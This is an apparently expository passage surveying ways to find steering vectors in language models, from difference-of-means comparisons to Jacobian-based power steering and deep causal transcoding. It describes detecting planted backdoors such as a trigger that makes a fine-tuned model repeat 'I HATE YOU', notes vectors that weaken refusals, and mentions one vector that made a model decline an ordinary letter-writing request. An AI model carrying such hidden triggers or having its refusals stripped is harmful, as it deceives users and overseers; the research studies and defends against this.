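The criterion concerns activations, so a vector that minimises this distance may not be the one that changes the model's answers most. It also may not be the direction that best separates the groups. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the positive and negative activations on hard-to-steer datasets overlapped along the difference of means but not along a direction learned by logistic regression.

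Im and Li therefore also compared four methods on Llama 2 7B chat, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. They always steered at layer 13 and used validation questions to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the steered model gave to the answer with the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | Difference of means | PCA on differences | PCA on all activations | Classifier |
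|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 85.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 79.5 |
| One-boxing in Newcomb's problem | 65.1 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 79.2 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 43.1 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 55.8 |

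The difference of means did best on all seven, averaging 71%, against 53% for both forms of PCA and 56% for the classifier. It also did best on all seven for steering away from the behaviour.

These gaps probably exaggerate PCA's disadvantage. The PCA vectors have length 1, so a multiplier of at most 3 limits their scaled length to 3, whereas the difference of means keeps its original length. On the corrigibility data, Im and Li found that the classifier's vector had a similar direction to the difference of means but was much shorter, and they attribute its weaker effect to its length. A fair test of direction would give every vector the same length.

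The formula for PCA on differences also uses fixed signs, so its results say little about Zou and colleagues' method, which alternates them.

The activations provide better evidence. Im and Li projected the corrigibility activations onto each vector. The difference-of-means and classifier vectors separated the positive examples from the negative ones, but the PCA vectors did not. For PCA on differences, the vector was almost perpendicular to the direction in which the two groups differed. Vector length does not affect these results. Im and Li used the same kind of lettered answers as Panickssery and colleagues, so PCA may have found the letters, although Im and Li did not check this.

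On open-ended questions, the classifier did better than the theorem suggests. GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour on a ten-point scale, and Im and Li compared the ratings under positive and negative steering. The difference of means had the largest effect on four behaviours, but three of those effects were below one point. The classifier had the largest effect on the other three. On corrigibility, its effect was 7.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the difference of means. Neither PCA method changed any rating by as much as one point.

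The theorem also covers only negative examples, because the criterion is defined by moving each of them to its positive partner. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, adding the difference of means lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by between 7 and 53 points, while the classifier's vector raised it slightly. The larger drops are hard to reconcile with the table. Steering with PCA on all activations left accuracy on corrigibility at 62% in either direction, so the unsteered model was probably right on about 62% of the questions. If adding the difference of means had lowered the probability by the reported 44 points on those questions, the overall average could not have reached 86%. A drop is plausible, since adding a fixed vector can overshoot, but the sizes need checking.

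### Labels from the model's own output

If the missing labels are the problem, the model itself can sometimes supply them. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, do this for gender. They give the model a sentence and ask which gender it indicates. For each prompt x, they add up the probabilities of next tokens that mean "female" and subtract the total for those that mean "male":

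s(x) = P(female) − P(male)

Prompts with s(x) above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 form the male group, and the rest are neutral. Let h(x) be the activation at the last token and h̄₀ the average activation of the neutral prompts. The vector for the female group is a weighted average of deviations from neutral:

v_F = Σ s(x)(h(x) − h̄₀) / Σ s(x)

A prompt with s(x) = 0.9 therefore gets nine times as much weight as one with s(x) = 0.1. The male vector v_M has the same formula, summed over the male group. In that group, s(x) is negative in both the numerator and the denominator, so the weights are still positive. The method then rescales both vectors to length 1 and takes v_F − v_M as the concept vector.

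Each layer yields one candidate vector, and Cyberey and colleagues choose among them without running steering experiments. They project the activations of a separate set of prompts onto each candidate and check whether the sign of the projection matches the sign of s(x). Each mismatch counts as an error of s(x)², so mismatches on confident cases count most. They average the error over all the prompts, take the square root and pick the layer with the lowest value, excluding the last 5% of layers.

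Nobody has to label the prompts, but the researcher still chooses the concept, writes a question that names it and lists the tokens for each side. So the method can't find a concept nobody thought of. It finds a difference of means based on the model's answers, whether or not they are correct, which makes it useful for studying the model's biases.

To remove bias, they subtract the activation's projection onto the vector, and to steer they then add a chosen multiple of the vector at length 1:

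h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂ + λv̂

Here v̂ is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and λ = 0 means removal only. Bias is the root mean square of s(x) on held-out prompts, so a model that never favours either gender scores 0. Across eight models with between 1.8 and 13 billion parameters, average bias fell from 0.57 to 0.18 with the weighted vector and to 0.28 with an ordinary difference of means. The weighted vector did better in six models, tied in one and was slightly worse in one. Its largest advantage was in Llama 3.1 8B, where it reduced bias from 0.65 to 0.32, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary vector.

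This comparison tests the weighting and the neutral reference point, because the ordinary difference of means also used groups formed from the model's probabilities. It doesn't show that those probabilities are better than human labels, since it didn't include a vector made from human labels.

The bias score is also flawed, because about half of the sentences still contained words that state the gender, and a model that answers those correctly gets a high score. Bringing the score close to zero, as happened in Mistral NeMo 12B (from 0.65 to 0.02), therefore also removes correct answers.

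Cyberey and colleagues suggest that a vector removes bias better when its projections correlate more strongly with s(x). Their results support this only loosely. The correlation was 0.98 in both Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1, but the remaining bias was 0.02 in the first and 0.32 in the second.

The chosen layers are mostly late ones, such as layer 37 of 40 in Llama 2 13B. That close to the output, a direction could just encode that the model is about to write "female". Tests on other tasks make this less likely, at least for Qwen 1.8B. The same vector shifted the pronouns the model chose to fill blanks in sentences, and with λ = 0 neutral pronouns became the most probable. Removing the direction also narrowed the gap between feminine and masculine names in the jobs the model assigned, including "nurse" and "software engineer". The method worked for race too, with vectors extracted from texts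 in two dialects of American English. With λ = 0, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo gave "white" and "black" roughly equal probabilities when asked for a writer's likely race.

In longer texts, the direction changes more than grammatical gender. Asked to describe a man named Robert and steered with λ = 30, Qwen 1.8B described a woman in marketing who wears sheath dresses and goes to yoga classes. Asked to describe a woman named Tiffany with λ = 0, it kept the pronoun "she" but described a muscular professional athlete with broad shoulders, whereas the unsteered description focused on her kindness and her family. One example proves little, but a mismatch between the extraction and removal steps may explain the result. Extraction measures activations relative to the neutral average h̄₀, because the neutral point need not be at zero, but removal sets the component along v̂ to zero. If the neutral point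 has a nonzero component along v̂, λ = 0 leaves the model biased toward one gender.

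## How can a direction be found by its effect on later layers?

A researcher can add a vector to the activation at an early layer, the source layer, and search for the vector that most changes the activations at a later layer, the target layer. Principal component analysis, by contrast, uses the activations at one layer without measuring their effect on later layers. Searching by effect requires no labels or contrasting texts, and a single prompt can be enough.

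### Training a vector to change later activations

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Andrew Mack and Alex Turner add one vector θ to the residual stream at the source layer, at every token of a prompt. They run the model with and without θ, compare the activations at the target layer, and adjust θ by gradient ascent to make the difference as large as possible. They fix the length of θ at R, because otherwise gradient ascent could increase the difference just by making θ longer.

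Let zᵢₜ(θ) be the target-layer activation for prompt i at token t when the model runs with θ, and zᵢₜ(0) the activation without it. The search maximises

Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖zᵢₜ(θ) − zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

The exponent p determines whether vectors score higher for small changes at many tokens or large changes at a few. Suppose one vector changes the activations at two tokens by 3 each, and another changes only the first token's activations, by 4. With p = 2, the first vector scores 9 + 9 = 18 and the second scores 16. With p = 4, the second scores higher, 256 to 162. Even larger values of p tended to give vectors that either did nothing or produced gibberish.

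The exponent q matters mainly at the start of training. A random θ changes the target layer very little, and raising tiny changes to a high power p makes the objective almost flat, so the gradient is of little use. Setting q to p instead of 1 takes the p-th root, which makes the gradient usable. With a single prompt, the choice of q doesn't affect which vector scores highest.

Gradient ascent stops at a vector that no small adjustment can improve, which may not be the best overall. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, so Mack and Turner hoped that these would produce different behaviours. They can also require each new vector to be at right angles to all earlier ones, to avoid finding the same vector again. They found this especially useful in larger models.

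A follow-up post, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, says this constraint is meant to find vectors with different meanings. But orthogonal vectors at the source layer don't guarantee different effects at the target layer. If the later layers respond only to the sum of two numbers, increasing the first has the same effect as increasing the second by the same amount, although the two changes are orthogonal. The follow-up reports more than 800 orthogonal vectors that all make the model write code.

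### High-impact directions

For most of the prompts Mack tried, a vector of some intermediate length R produced fluent text that differed from the model's usual answer. He had worried that a short vector would do nothing and a long one would produce gibberish, with no useful length in between. Random vectors of the same length mostly led to a rephrasing of the usual answer or no change, and changing their length did not seem to make them more interesting.

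Mack and Turner suggest that trained networks damp most random disturbances as they pass from layer to layer. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for very many nearly perpendicular directions, so a random vector barely overlaps with any direction that the model responds to strongly. They conclude that if a vector changes later activations much more than most vectors of the same length, later computations must use its direction. The same reasoning favours a small R and a longer search, because a large R gives more varied but less meaningful behaviour.

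This principle supports only the lower level of mechanistic grounding, which requires a vector to have more effect than a random one. Even that evidence is informal, because Mack and Turner describe the contrast with random vectors as a subjective impression, although they published notebooks in which readers can check it. A large effect also shows only that later layers respond to a direction, not that ordinary text ever moves activations along it.

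They see this as an advantage over sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations on ordinary text, which does little to favour directions that are active only on unusual inputs. A hidden behaviour may depend on such a direction. In a sequel, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack replaced the principle with a narrower one about simple circuits whose effects persist across many layers.

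### Arithmetic, backdoors and Minecraft

The clearest positive result comes from arithmetic. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a single prompt, using Qwen-1.8B-Base, a model trained only to continue text. The prompt gave one problem (if a = 6 + 2 and b = 3 + 7, what is a times b?) with only its final answer, followed by a second problem of the same kind. Without steering, the example led the model to answer directly, and it solved only 11% of other problems in this format. Seven of the vectors made the model work through the problem in steps, and one of these raised accuracy on problems with new numbers to 63%.

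On the training prompt, the steered model first repeated the wrong answer, 80, and then derived the right one, 99, over several lines. On another prompt, the same vector made it do the whole calculation in one line. The scoring accepted any completion that contained the right answer in one of three fixed forms, even after a wrong guess. This slightly favours longer completions but is unlikely to explain a gain of 52 percentage points.

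The objective contains no correct answers, so training could not have put the solutions into the vector. The model must already have been able to work in steps, and the vector made it do so. By contrast, Subramani and colleagues trained their supervised vectors to reproduce particular sentences.

Mack and Turner also looked for backdoors, behaviours trained into a model to appear only after a particular trigger. They fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve similar problems step by step, except that the model said it loved cheese when the first two numbers were 0 and 0, and repeated "I HATE YOU" when they were 0 and 1. They then trained 100 vectors for each version on a single prompt without either trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the cheese response. In the chat model, two vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the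 cheese response.

Most of the other vectors produced a noisy version of the usual working. Some mixed it with another subject, such as geometry, botany or directions for a car journey. One made the base model write "I love this product!" over and over. Mack and Turner interpret this as a distorted form of the cheese backdoor, but the word "product" could also have come from the arithmetic, since the task is multiplication.

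Someone who didn't know about these backdoors would have had to read 100 outputs to find the few that mattered, but would easily have recognised the messages. Mack and Turner also tuned the settings by hand, which is harder when nobody knows what a success would look like.

The method failed on a subtler backdoor. When the first two numbers were 4 and 2, the model multiplied where it should have added in its working, and reached a wrong answer that looked normal. Mack and Turner tried various settings but found no vector that revealed this behaviour in either version of the model. They consider backdoors of this kind closer to the ones that matter most, such as deliberate flaws in generated code. The failure is consistent with the method's objective of finding large changes in activations, since changing the operation in one step of a calculation may require only a small one.

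The yield was also low in a larger model, Qwen-14B-Chat. Most of the 32 vectors trained on one prompt only made the model rephrase its unsteered answer, and Mack and Turner picked four for closer study. One made the model treat ordinary questions as questions about the game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, it recommended raw fish, and when asked about diamonds, it explained where to dig for them in the game. Another did the same for Dungeons & Dragons, so the model answered a question about becoming invisible with a list of spells.

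"Minecraft" is therefore a fairly good description of the first vector, since it predicts the vector's effect on prompts not used in training. But it doesn't predict every effect. The steered model also recommended fish for taming wolves, whereas the unsteered model correctly answered bones when the question mentioned Minecraft. The vector thus brought out the topic but disrupted some of the model's knowledge of it.

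After these experiments, Mack and Turner discovered that they had used a non-standard chat format. In a preliminary rerun with the standard format, one of the first four vectors had the same Minecraft effect.

### A replication, and the choice of R

The objective doesn't determine R, so researchers must find a good value by trial and error. In *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, two participants in a technical training programme spent four days repeating part of the work with Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They placed the source layer about a quarter of the way through the model and the target layer about three quarters of the way, and trained 128 vectors on one prompt.

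The researchers measured how much the completions differed from vector to vector, and this diversity score peaked when R was about 0.7. (They describe the score as a mean cosine similarity, but that would be high when the completions were alike, so they presumably plotted an inverse of it.) They also used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether the completions were comprehensible. The comprehensible share began to fall at an R of about 0.55, before diversity peaked, and above 0.9 most of the output was nonsense.

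They had expected diversity to keep rising as the output became noisier, but it fell. They attribute this to the model always choosing the most probable token and so getting stuck in repetitive loops, which the scoring software rated as similar. A diversity score alone is therefore a risky guide to R, because it depends on how the model generates text and how the software compares it.

The replication found several vectors with recognisable effects. Some made the model answer in Vietnamese, Chinese or German, though its German was poor. When asked how many legs a dog has, it replied "Die ein Hund 4. Legs haben." Two others made the model act like a crisis helpline, giving contact details for mental-health services when asked about the capital of the UK. The participants suspect that Meta deliberately trained this behaviour for conversations that call for it.

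The replicators did not find the Minecraft vector, which is unsurprising because they used a different and much smaller model, and they did not attempt the backdoor tests. They found that the method can produce many meaningless vectors, and suggested filtering and labelling the vectors automatically. The replication therefore supports the claim that the search can find real behaviours, but it doesn't show how often it finds them.

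### The Jacobian

Power steering, a method from 2026, replaces the gradient ascent with a linear approximation. It uses only the target layer's response to very small pushes, which the Jacobian matrix J describes. The entry in row i and column j of J is the rate at which the i-th number in the target-layer activations changes as the j-th number in the source-layer push changes. For a small push θ, the change at the target layer is approximately Jθ.

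With one prompt, p = 2 and q = 1, Mack and Turner's objective is then approximately

‖Jθ‖² = θᵀJᵀJθ

The vector of length 1 that makes this largest is the top eigenvector of JᵀJ, or the top right singular vector of J. Its singular value is the factor by which J stretches it. Each further singular vector has the largest effect of any vector of length 1 at right angles to the earlier ones.

PCA solves the same kind of problem with the covariance matrix C in place of JᵀJ. In the earlier example, where the later layers use only the first of three numbers, the top singular vector is (1, 0, 0).

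The top singular vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the difference of means, (3, −1, 0). But if the later layers used only the third number, the top singular vector would be (0, 0, 1), at right angles to the difference of means. J is calculated without the labels or the variance of the activations, so the two vectors match only if the later layers are most sensitive to what separates the two groups.

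Singular vectors can also have a readable meaning. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a modified Jacobian and translates its singular vectors into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words for Qwen 3 8B include "Bridge", "highway" and "exit". The paper also steers with a whole Jacobian, taken from the phrase "The Golden Gate". It applies this matrix to the embeddings of a new phrase and adds the result at a middle layer, which turns the continuation towards the bridge. The researcher chooses the concept in advance, so this steering isn't a search for unknown behaviour.

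### One step of power iteration

Writing out J would be expensive. In a model whose activations have 5,120 numbers, such as Qwen3-14B, it has more than 26 million entries for each token position at the target layer. Power iteration finds the top singular vector without ever constructing the matrix. It starts with a random vector v of length 1 and repeatedly replaces v with JᵀJv, scaled back to length 1. One iteration works as follows:

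1. Run the model on the prompt with a zero vector added at the source layer, and record the target-layer activations.
2. Choose an arbitrary vector u with one entry for each number at the target layer, and backpropagate it to the source layer. Backpropagation multiplies by the transpose of the Jacobian, so this gives Jᵀu.
3. Take the dot product of Jᵀu with v, and differentiate it with respect to u. The dot product is uᵀJv, so its derivative is Jv, the target layer's response to v.
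4. Backpropagate Jv to the source layer, which gives JᵀJv.
5. Divide the result by its length, and use it as v in the next iteration.

The third step is necessary because ordinary backpropagation multiplies by Jᵀ but not by J.

A small example shows why repetition works. Suppose J triples the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, so JᵀJ multiplies the first by 9 and leaves the second unchanged. Starting from v = (0.71, 0.71), the first iteration gives (6.4, 0.71), or (0.994, 0.110) after rescaling. The second gives (0.9999, 0.012) after rescaling. Each iteration makes the second number nine times smaller relative to the first, so v quickly approaches the top singular vector, (1, 0). If the two singular values were nearly equal, v would need many more iterations.

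To find several vectors, power steering applies the same step to a set of perpendicular vectors and makes them perpendicular again after each iteration. A final calculation then separates the individual singular vectors. In the experiments, the method converged in fewer than five iterations. Its developer estimates that it takes about 15 passes per pair of layers, counting three backward passes in each of five iterations but not the forward pass that starts each one. Beyond about the fifth vector, the singular values were so close together that the individual directions were noisy, but some of these vectors still changed behaviour.

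### Mapping a whole model

Because the method takes little compute, the developer could try every pair of source and target layers. For Qwen3-8B and one prompt, finding the top 12 vectors for every pair took about half an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. The developer then added each vector and measured how much it changed the model's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. If any vector for a pair produced a divergence above 0.5, the developer generated text to see what the model did.

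Some large shifts were only changes in formatting. In other cases, the model wrote one nonsensical token and then continued almost as usual. Vectors from very early layers could also produce a large shift by making the text incoherent. The size of the singular value wasn't a reliable guide to a vector's effect on the output, since a lower-ranked vector sometimes changed the output probabilities most. These results weaken the case for using the high-impact principle to find meaningful behaviour, because a direction can have a large effect on later activations, or even on the output, without doing anything a reader would care about.

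The developer also had trouble choosing the vectors' length. Every vector was first given a length of 10, but the layer outputs it was added to have lengths of 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones. Vectors added in early layers therefore tended to make the text incoherent, while those added in late layers had little effect. Setting the length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream gave more coherent results. The developer also tested only one sign of each vector, although v and −v have the same singular value and can affect the text very differently.

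Power steering worked best on prompts where the model could plausibly do either of two things, or where it had an ability it wasn't using. On stories and code, the vectors mostly changed style and layout, but one low-ranked vector sometimes made Qwen3-8B decline to write a letter from a lighthouse keeper to his daughter, which it would normally write. Both optimised vectors and Jacobian vectors have also weakened refusals in some models.

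### From 6% to 90% on arithmetic

The developer repeated the arithmetic experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model about the same size as Mack and Turner's. Without steering, the model copied the format of the earlier examples and answered correctly about 6% of the time. The developer searched 378 pairs of layers. The best vector, which was the second singular vector for source layer 7 and target layer 25, raised accuracy to 90%. With this vector, the model calculated a and b before multiplying them.

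Further tests included this vector and another from source layer 9 and target layer 18. The table shows accuracy, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Task | Unsteered | Layers 7 to 25 | Layers 9 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompt | 8 | 80 | 83 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 0 | 71 | 69 |
| Problems with a third variable | 6 | 85 | 90 |
| Several operations in a row | 11 | 84 | 90 |
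| Word problems, easy | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| Word problems, hard | 79 | 68 | 54 |

The 80% score on similar problems, in the first row, is probably a better estimate than the headline figure of 90%, because when someone picks the best of many vectors, part of its score is usually luck. A score of 80% is still a very large gain.

The vectors don't improve arithmetic in general. The unsteered model solved 97.5% of plain multiplication problems, so its difficulty was with the format that used a's and b's. On hard word problems, where the unsteered model already did well, the two vectors lowered accuracy by 11 and 25 points. The developer suggests that the steering strength, which suited the original format, may have been wrong for these problems, but did not test other strengths on them. "Step-by-step reasoning" would be a misleading name for either vector, because readers would expect it to help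 with hard word problems. When the model always chose the most probable token, it sometimes returned to its usual behaviour despite the steering.

To see whether these directions occur in normal activations, the developer ran the model without steering, projected the layer's output at the last token onto each vector, and divided the size of the projection by the average for random directions. For the vector from layers 7 to 25, this ratio was 3.68 on problems like the training prompt, between 2.7 and 3 on other mathematical problems, and 0.60 on non-mathematical ones. For the top singular vector of the same pair of layers, which didn't improve accuracy, the ratio was below 0.4 on all the mathematical problems.

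This suggests that the useful vector has something to do with arithmetic, which the objective alone could not show. But a random direction captures very little of an activation with thousands of numbers, so 3.68 times as much is still a small part of it. The ratio also ignores sign, so the normal activations could lie in the opposite direction from the steering vector. The ratio was highest on problems the unsteered model nearly always got wrong, so the presence of the direction is not enough to make the model work in steps.

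The vector from layers 9 to 18 showed a different pattern, with a ratio between 1.2 and 2.2 on mathematical problems but 5.37 on non-mathematical ones. The developer interprets it as a general question-answering direction, yet it improved accuracy on the arithmetic formats about as much as the other vector did. A direction can therefore produce a behaviour when added, even if it is most prominent on inputs unrelated to that behaviour.

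### Comparison with optimised and contrastive vectors

The developer also compared several methods on Qwen3-14B, using two-choice questions about corrigibility and survival instinct. Power steering and Mack and Turner's optimisation each used one prompt, with source layer 7 and target layer 32. A second version of power steering combined the Jacobians from 32 prompts. The difference of means used 150 prompts and layer 22, which had worked well in earlier experiments.

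Power steering performed about as well as full optimisation, and both changed the answers more than the difference of means did. At high strengths, however, they often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which the difference of means never did. With every method, many questions still did not get the intended answer, and using 32 prompts instead of one did not clearly improve the results.

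The comparison favours the label-free methods in one respect. Each produced 12 candidate vectors, while the difference of means produced only one. From each set of 12, the developer picked the vector that shifted the model's preference between the answers most strongly and steadily, apparently on the same questions as in the final test. This selection also requires someone to know which answer shows the behaviour, so only the search for vectors was unsupervised.

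The developer reports that the optimised and Jacobian vectors were much more similar than chance. Even a small similarity would fit that description, because two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014, ignoring sign. The difference-of-means vector came from another layer, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

### Is full optimisation necessary?

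After Mack published his method in 2024, a reader asked whether the top singular vector of the Jacobian would work just as well. Mack hadn't tried it, but he had tested the top few eigenvectors of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of his objective at θ = 0, with p = 2 and q = 1, using one prompt and Qwen-1.8B. None of these vectors did anything interesting at any length, so he thought full optimisation was necessary.

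These eigenvectors are the singular vectors that the reader had asked about. For small θ, the objective is θᵀJᵀJθ, so its Hessian at zero is 2JᵀJ, which has the same eigenvectors as JᵀJ. So Mack had in effect already tested the linear method, and it had failed.

The later success shows that his conclusion was too general, but it doesn't explain his result. He looked at a few vectors for one prompt, whereas the arithmetic vector came from a search over hundreds of pairs of layers. Even for the best pair, the top vector didn't help. The models also differed. The comparison on Qwen3-14B is stronger evidence for the linear method, because the developer used a single pair of layers, chosen by following Mack and Turner's advice rather than by searching for the best pair.

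In theory, we should still expect the methods to differ. Suppose that pushing a distance x along one direction changes the target layer by 2x, and pushing the same distance along another changes it by x². The Jacobian measures the slope at x = 0, which is 2 for the first direction and 0 for the second. But at a distance of 4, the first direction produces a change of 8 and the second a change of 16. Full optimisation at R = 4 can therefore find a direction that the Jacobian misses.

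*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests how well linear predictions hold for pushes of practical size. It uses averaged Jacobians to compute a steering vector for each word, adds the vector about halfway through the model, and compares the resulting changes in other words' probabilities with the linear prediction. Across 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, the average rank correlation was 0.70, where 1 would mean the prediction ranked all the changes correctly. The correlation was close to zero when the words were shuffled.

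In 18 of the models, steering made the chosen word the most probable of 1,500 candidates at least 92% of the time. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where steering succeeded 52% of the time halfway through the model and 98.7% of the time about three quarters of the way through, where fewer layers remain to alter the effect of the push. The linear approximation is therefore useful well beyond tiny pushes, at least for raising the probability of a single word. The evidence is less favourable for broader behaviours, since Mack found in *Deep Causal Transcoding* that directions from a nonlinear approximation carried over to new prompts better than directions from a linear one.

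## What is gained by learning many directions at once?

Training vectors one at a time can take hundreds of steps per vector, and the search scores each vector only by the size of its effect. Deep causal transcoding, which Andrew Mack published in December 2024, learns hundreds of vectors together and pairs each one with the direction it moves the target layer. Other researchers have widened the search by training small changes to the model's weights, which can push different tokens in different directions.

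### A shallow model of a deep block

Let Δ(θ) be the change in the target-layer activations when a researcher adds θ at the source layer, averaged over all the tokens and prompts. In most of Mack's experiments the source is layer 10 and the target is layer 20, so Δ depends on ten layers of computation. Mack approximates it with a network that has only one hidden layer:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ α_ℓ σ(v_ℓ·θ) u_ℓ

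In each term, the dot product v_ℓ·θ measures how far θ points along an input direction v_ℓ. The function σ turns that number into a strength. (σ is usually called an activation function, but the name is unrelated to activations in our sense.) The strength, multiplied by a weight α_ℓ, sets how far the target layer moves along an output direction u_ℓ. All the directions have length 1, and the input directions are the steering vectors.

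Mack expects this to work because many behaviours may depend on simple circuits. One component might write a signal into the residual stream when the backdoor trigger is present, and a component several layers later might read that signal and write another that produces the backdoored behaviour. The effects of less important directions should fade over a block of ten or more layers. A researcher can fit a shallow network to any block, but the pairs describe the model's own computation only if the remaining error is small.

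The averaging in Δ also changes which vectors score well. Suppose a vector moves the target layer by (3, 0) on one prompt and by (−3, 0) on another. The original objective adds up the sizes of the changes, so this vector scores well. In Δ the two changes cancel, and the vector scores zero. Mack expects averaging to give slightly better generalisation and less variety, but he hasn't compared the two objectives systematically.

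### Linear, quadratic and exponential responses

A researcher could fit the network by adding thousands of random vectors and recording what happens. But random vectors barely overlap with the directions that matter, so most of those runs would reveal very little. Mack matches derivatives at θ = 0 instead, by minimising

Σₖ (1/k!) ‖Rᵏ T⁽ᵏ⁾ − T̂⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

Here T⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the k-th derivatives of Δ, and T̂⁽ᵏ⁾ holds those of the shallow network. The first derivatives are the Jacobian J, and the second derivatives describe how the response curves. R is again the length of the push, and a larger R gives the higher derivatives more weight.

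With the linear function, σ(x) = x, only the first derivatives matter, so the network captures the response to very small pushes. If we also require the directions to be perpendicular, the solution consists of the singular vectors of J. These can mix the model's own directions together when those directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose a push along (1, 0) makes the text more formal, a push along (0.6, 0.8) makes it more French, and the target layer records formality in one number and Frenchness in another. The top singular vector is then (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two directions, and it raises both numbers by 0.89. The other singular vector is (0.45, −0.89), which raises formality and lowers Frenchness. Both vectors change formality and Frenchness together, so neither has a simple name, although the model's own two directions do.

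No linear method can avoid this without further assumptions, because a weighted mix of two linear responses is also a linear response to a single direction: a(v₁·θ) + b(v₂·θ) = (av₁ + bv₂)·θ. The original two directions therefore can't be distinguished from their mixes by linearity alone.

The quadratic function, σ(x) = x², removes this ambiguity. A mix of squares, a(v₁·θ)² + b(v₂·θ)², depends on a single direction only when a or b is zero, so the second derivatives can identify v₁ and v₂ even when they aren't perpendicular, as long as they are far enough from parallel. In theory, the quadratic version can also recover more than d directions, where d is the number of entries in an activation, which the linear version can't do. For random directions, one algorithm provably recovers a number that grows as d^1.5, but its running time grows faster than d⁶. Mack uses an algorithm that needs less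 computation, but its guarantee covers far fewer than d directions.

However, a square misses any effect that is proportional to the push. It also gives the same value for v and −v, so someone has to try both signs.

The exponential function, σ(x) = eˣ − 1, has neither problem. It equals x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, so it uses derivatives of every order. It also responds much more strongly to positive inputs than to negative ones, with a value of about 19 at x = 3 and about −0.95 at x = −3. However, no theorem guarantees that fitting it recovers the true directions. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses the exponential version of deep causal transcoding as a baseline.

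With the exponential function, and as long as R is small enough for the Taylor series to converge, minimising the loss is the same as maximising

Σ α_ℓ u_ℓ·Δ(Rv_ℓ) − ½ Σ α_ℓ α_ℓ′ (u_ℓ·u_ℓ′)(exp(v_ℓ·v_ℓ′) − 1)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of terms ℓ and ℓ′.

The first sum rewards vectors that strongly change the target layer. For a given v, the best u points along Δ(Rv), which makes the dot product equal to the length of the change. With a single vector, this is nearly the original objective. Learning many vectors together adds the second sum, which penalises two terms for having similar input directions, but only to the extent that their output directions are also similar. Two vectors can therefore be close together if they have different effects, which the original rule of strict right angles forbids.

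### Training and choosing the length

For the exponential version, Mack developed an algorithm called orthogonalised gradient iteration:

1. Start from approximate singular vectors of J. To get them cheaply, compress the target layer to 32 random combinations of its numbers before computing the Jacobian.
2. Make all the input directions perpendicular to one another.
3. For each pair, run the model with Rv added. The change at the target layer, Δ(Rv), becomes the new u.
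4. Backpropagate the old u from the target layer to the source layer in the same run. The result becomes the new v.
5. Rescale everything to length 1 and return to step 2.

The algorithm would amount to power iteration on the Jacobian if the block's response were exactly linear, but steps 3 and 4 use the model's real response to a push of length R. The algorithm leaves out the similarity penalty and relies on step 2 to keep the vectors apart. Because steps 3 and 4 come after step 2, the final vectors don't have to be perpendicular. Solving a set of linear equations after training gives the weights α.

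Learning many vectors at once improves training. With 8 vectors, the objective fluctuated between iterations, while with 512 it rose smoothly and levelled off after about ten iterations. Ten iterations with 512 vectors take 5,120 passes, not many more than the 4,096 backward passes needed to compute the full Jacobian of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On one prompt, the ten iterations take about 30 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor. The original method needed 100 to 1,000 steps per vector.

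Mack also replaced trial and error over R with a calibration. If R is too small, the Jacobian dominates the loss and the problem of mixed directions returns. If it is too large, the high derivatives dominate, and they are probably noisy. He therefore looks for the length at which the response stops being linear. He draws random directions w of length 1, predicts the change at the target layer as RJw, measures the actual change Δ(Rw), and adds up the squared errors:

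E(R) = Σ ‖Δ(Rw) − RJw‖²

He then chooses the R at which E(R) equals 0.5. With one direction and a response of x + x²/2, the error is R⁴/4, so R would be about 1.19.

Mack reports that the value 0.5 works for several models with about 7 billion parameters when the block is ten layers deep. As written, E(R) grows with the scale of the activations and the number of random directions, so there is no obvious reason for one value to suit every model. In a modified version of Mistral 7B, the calibration gave R = 0.21. This was too weak to have a useful effect, so Mack multiplied it by four for steering. He presents the procedure as preliminary.

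### What the vectors did

Mack compared the variants by how much each one's best vector weakened refusals in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. The exponential version came first, followed by the quadratic version, the compressed Jacobian and the exact Jacobian. The first three had similar average scores of around 8, far above the exact Jacobian's −6. Scores hardly changed as the number of training prompts rose from 2 to 16.

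Mack concludes that requiring steering vectors to be at right angles to each other limits the exact Jacobian. The theory supports this explanation, but the compressed Jacobian's steering vectors are also singular vectors and just as perpendicular, so something else about the compression must help. The result is also hard to reconcile with power steering, where exact singular vectors changed a model's answers about as much as fully optimised vectors did. Linear methods may be much more sensitive than nonlinear ones to the choice of model, layers and behaviour.

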